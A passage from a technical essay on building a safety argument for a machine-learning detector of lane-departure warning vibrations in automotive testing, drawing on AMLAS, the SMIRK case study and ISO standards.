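### What AMLAS and SMIRK offer

None of this provides a detailed method for arguing that a learned component is good enough. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide one for components that become part of autonomous systems. It has six stages and, as Borg and colleagues count them, produces 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. It also includes reusable patterns for the argument. Most of it can be adapted to an offline detector:

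| AMLAS stage | Adapted to a warning detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | List the test verdicts that depend on the detector and the errors that could hide a fault |
| 2. Safety requirements | For example, false detections in under 1% of runs without a warning, and start times within 0.04 s |
| 3. Data | Collect runs with and without warnings, labelled from an independent record |
| 4. Training | Choose the network and threshold using internal test data only |
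| 5. Verification | Test on data that has not influenced the training in any way |
| 6. Deployment | Test the whole chain in the laboratory, from the torque sensor to the verdict |

The first step of AMLAS is the difficult one to adapt, because it starts from the safety requirements of the system that will contain the component. No vehicle contains the offline detector, so the laboratory has to derive the requirements from the verdicts instead. For example, the figure of 0.04 s comes from the position error allowable in a verdict.

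Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a simulator. They published the software and the complete safety case under an open-source licence, and believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. Although they deliberately restricted SMIRK to very simple operating conditions, the safety case was still large. It is a good guide to how much documentation such a case needs. Because all the driving was simulated, the safety case isn't evidence that a similar system would be safe on a road.

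SMIRK uses a YOLO network to find pedestrians, and the warning detector uses YOLO to find vibrations, so some lessons from SMIRK apply directly. One is that simulated data is a particularly limited source of negative examples (scenes with nothing to detect), because a simulator contains only the distractions that somebody thought to include. For steering signals, this is a reason to take negative examples from real runs with the warning switched off rather than from artificial background noise.

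Borg and colleagues also found that evaluating object detection is unintuitive enough that a team needs training in it. Suppose a vibration lasts 1.1 s and the detector's box starts 0.1 s too early but ends correctly. The overlap is 1.1/1.2, or 92%, which most evaluations would count as excellent. But if the car is drifting sideways at 0.7 m/s, the 0.1 s error shifts its measured position at the start of the vibration by 7 cm.

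Their third lesson is that the whole team has to agree on the fitness function, the formula for choosing between candidate networks, because it reflects decisions about which errors matter most. A team that picks the warning detector with the highest combined precision and recall has decided, perhaps without noticing, that hiding a fault is no worse than causing a needless review.

SMIRK and AMLAS don't cover most of the issues specific to an offline tool. They don't supply a tool confidence level or address the risk that an engineer may stop checking the detector's output after a hundred correct results. A carmaker can also alter the warning vibration, and so what the detector must recognise, without telling the laboratory, whereas SMIRK's developers decide when to change SMIRK. An argument for the detector therefore needs the tool analysis from ISO 26262 as well as the evidence from AMLAS.

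### Where the detector strengthens the argument

The detector's most straightforward benefit is consistent start times. Two engineers may place the start of a faint vibration 0.1 s apart, a difference of 7 cm at 0.7 m/s. A fixed version of the detector gives the same start for the same recording every time, which makes comparisons between cars or software versions fairer. These times can still share a systematic error, so the laboratory has to correct for the detector's bias first.

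A detector also makes it practical to repeat the tests after every software update. If a carmaker issues 12 updates a year and drives 50 runs after each, it has 600 runs to analyse. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. If the detector leaves only a tenth of the runs for people to review, that falls to 5 hours. Someone still has to drive the runs and recheck the detector on the updated car.

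A detector could help most by screening recordings of ordinary driving, where manufacturers can find the unknown scenarios they are meant to look for under ISO 21448. In NHTSA's road trial, one system warned of barely half the departures on a single stretch of road that looked unremarkable to the experimenters. A detector could find such places by searching recordings from thousands of cars for departures that drew no warning. People then need to check the detected events on video, along with a sample of the driving that the detector rejected, and work out why the warnings were missed. The manufacturer can then add the scenario to its tests.

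### Where the detector weakens it

Detector errors that hide a missing warning do the most damage, because they remove evidence that the car failed. Two defences are to cross-check the detector's output against the vehicle's data bus and to limit what the detector may decide.

*Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (Abboush, 2026) describes a suitable arrangement, though for a different task. An automated check first picks out recordings that violate a safety requirement. A language model then examines them to identify where the fault is and write a justification. If the model is wrong, an engineer may look in the wrong place, but the violation stays on the list of violations.

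For LDW, a simple rule could list every run in which the tyre went more than 0.3 m past the line and no warning request appeared on the vehicle's data bus in time. A learned model could then sort these runs by likely cause, such as rain, a worn line or suppression by the indicator. The model would be allowed to add runs to the list but not remove any. This restriction protects only against the model's errors, so a failure may still never reach the list if the rule relies on poor position data.

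Labels from the car's own camera are a less obvious weakness in the argument, because they leave out the departures that the camera missed. Measuring the car's position independently of the camera remedies this. The safety case should also state where the labels came from, so that an assessor can see whether the evidence is independent.

A third weakness is applying results to vehicles the laboratory hasn't tested. The laboratory can easily mistake a precision of 0.97 on one collection of recordings for the detector's precision in general. To prevent this, the safety case should list the steering wheels, warning designs and sensors on which the detector has passed its checks. For any other car, the laboratory should review every run until it has enough results to extend the list.

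A million warnings in a year is evidence only that the function was switched on and that something triggered it, though manufacturers may also be tempted to offer such counts as proof of safety. Suppose an update raises the rate from 6 to 9 warnings per 100 km while the number of departures stays the same. The car may now warn in 8 of those departures instead of 5, which would be an improvement. But the same increase could occur if it still warns in 5, and the extra warnings may then be false alarms that will persuade drivers to switch the function off.

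The remedy is to report each count alongside the number of departures recorded by an independent source, the share of departures that got no warning, and the share of warnings given without cause. These figures describe only what the car did, so any claim that the warning prevents crashes still needs crash data.

Assessors may be unsure how to treat such evidence. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that assessment bodies such as TÜV and UL do not yet have formal acceptance criteria for certification evidence produced by machine learning. That paper mainly covers generated documents and analyses, which are harder to check than a time stamp on a recording. Even so, a manufacturer would be wise to agree with its assessor on the cross-checks, the error limits and the share of runs for human review before testing begins, when neither side knows which choice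 would favour the car.
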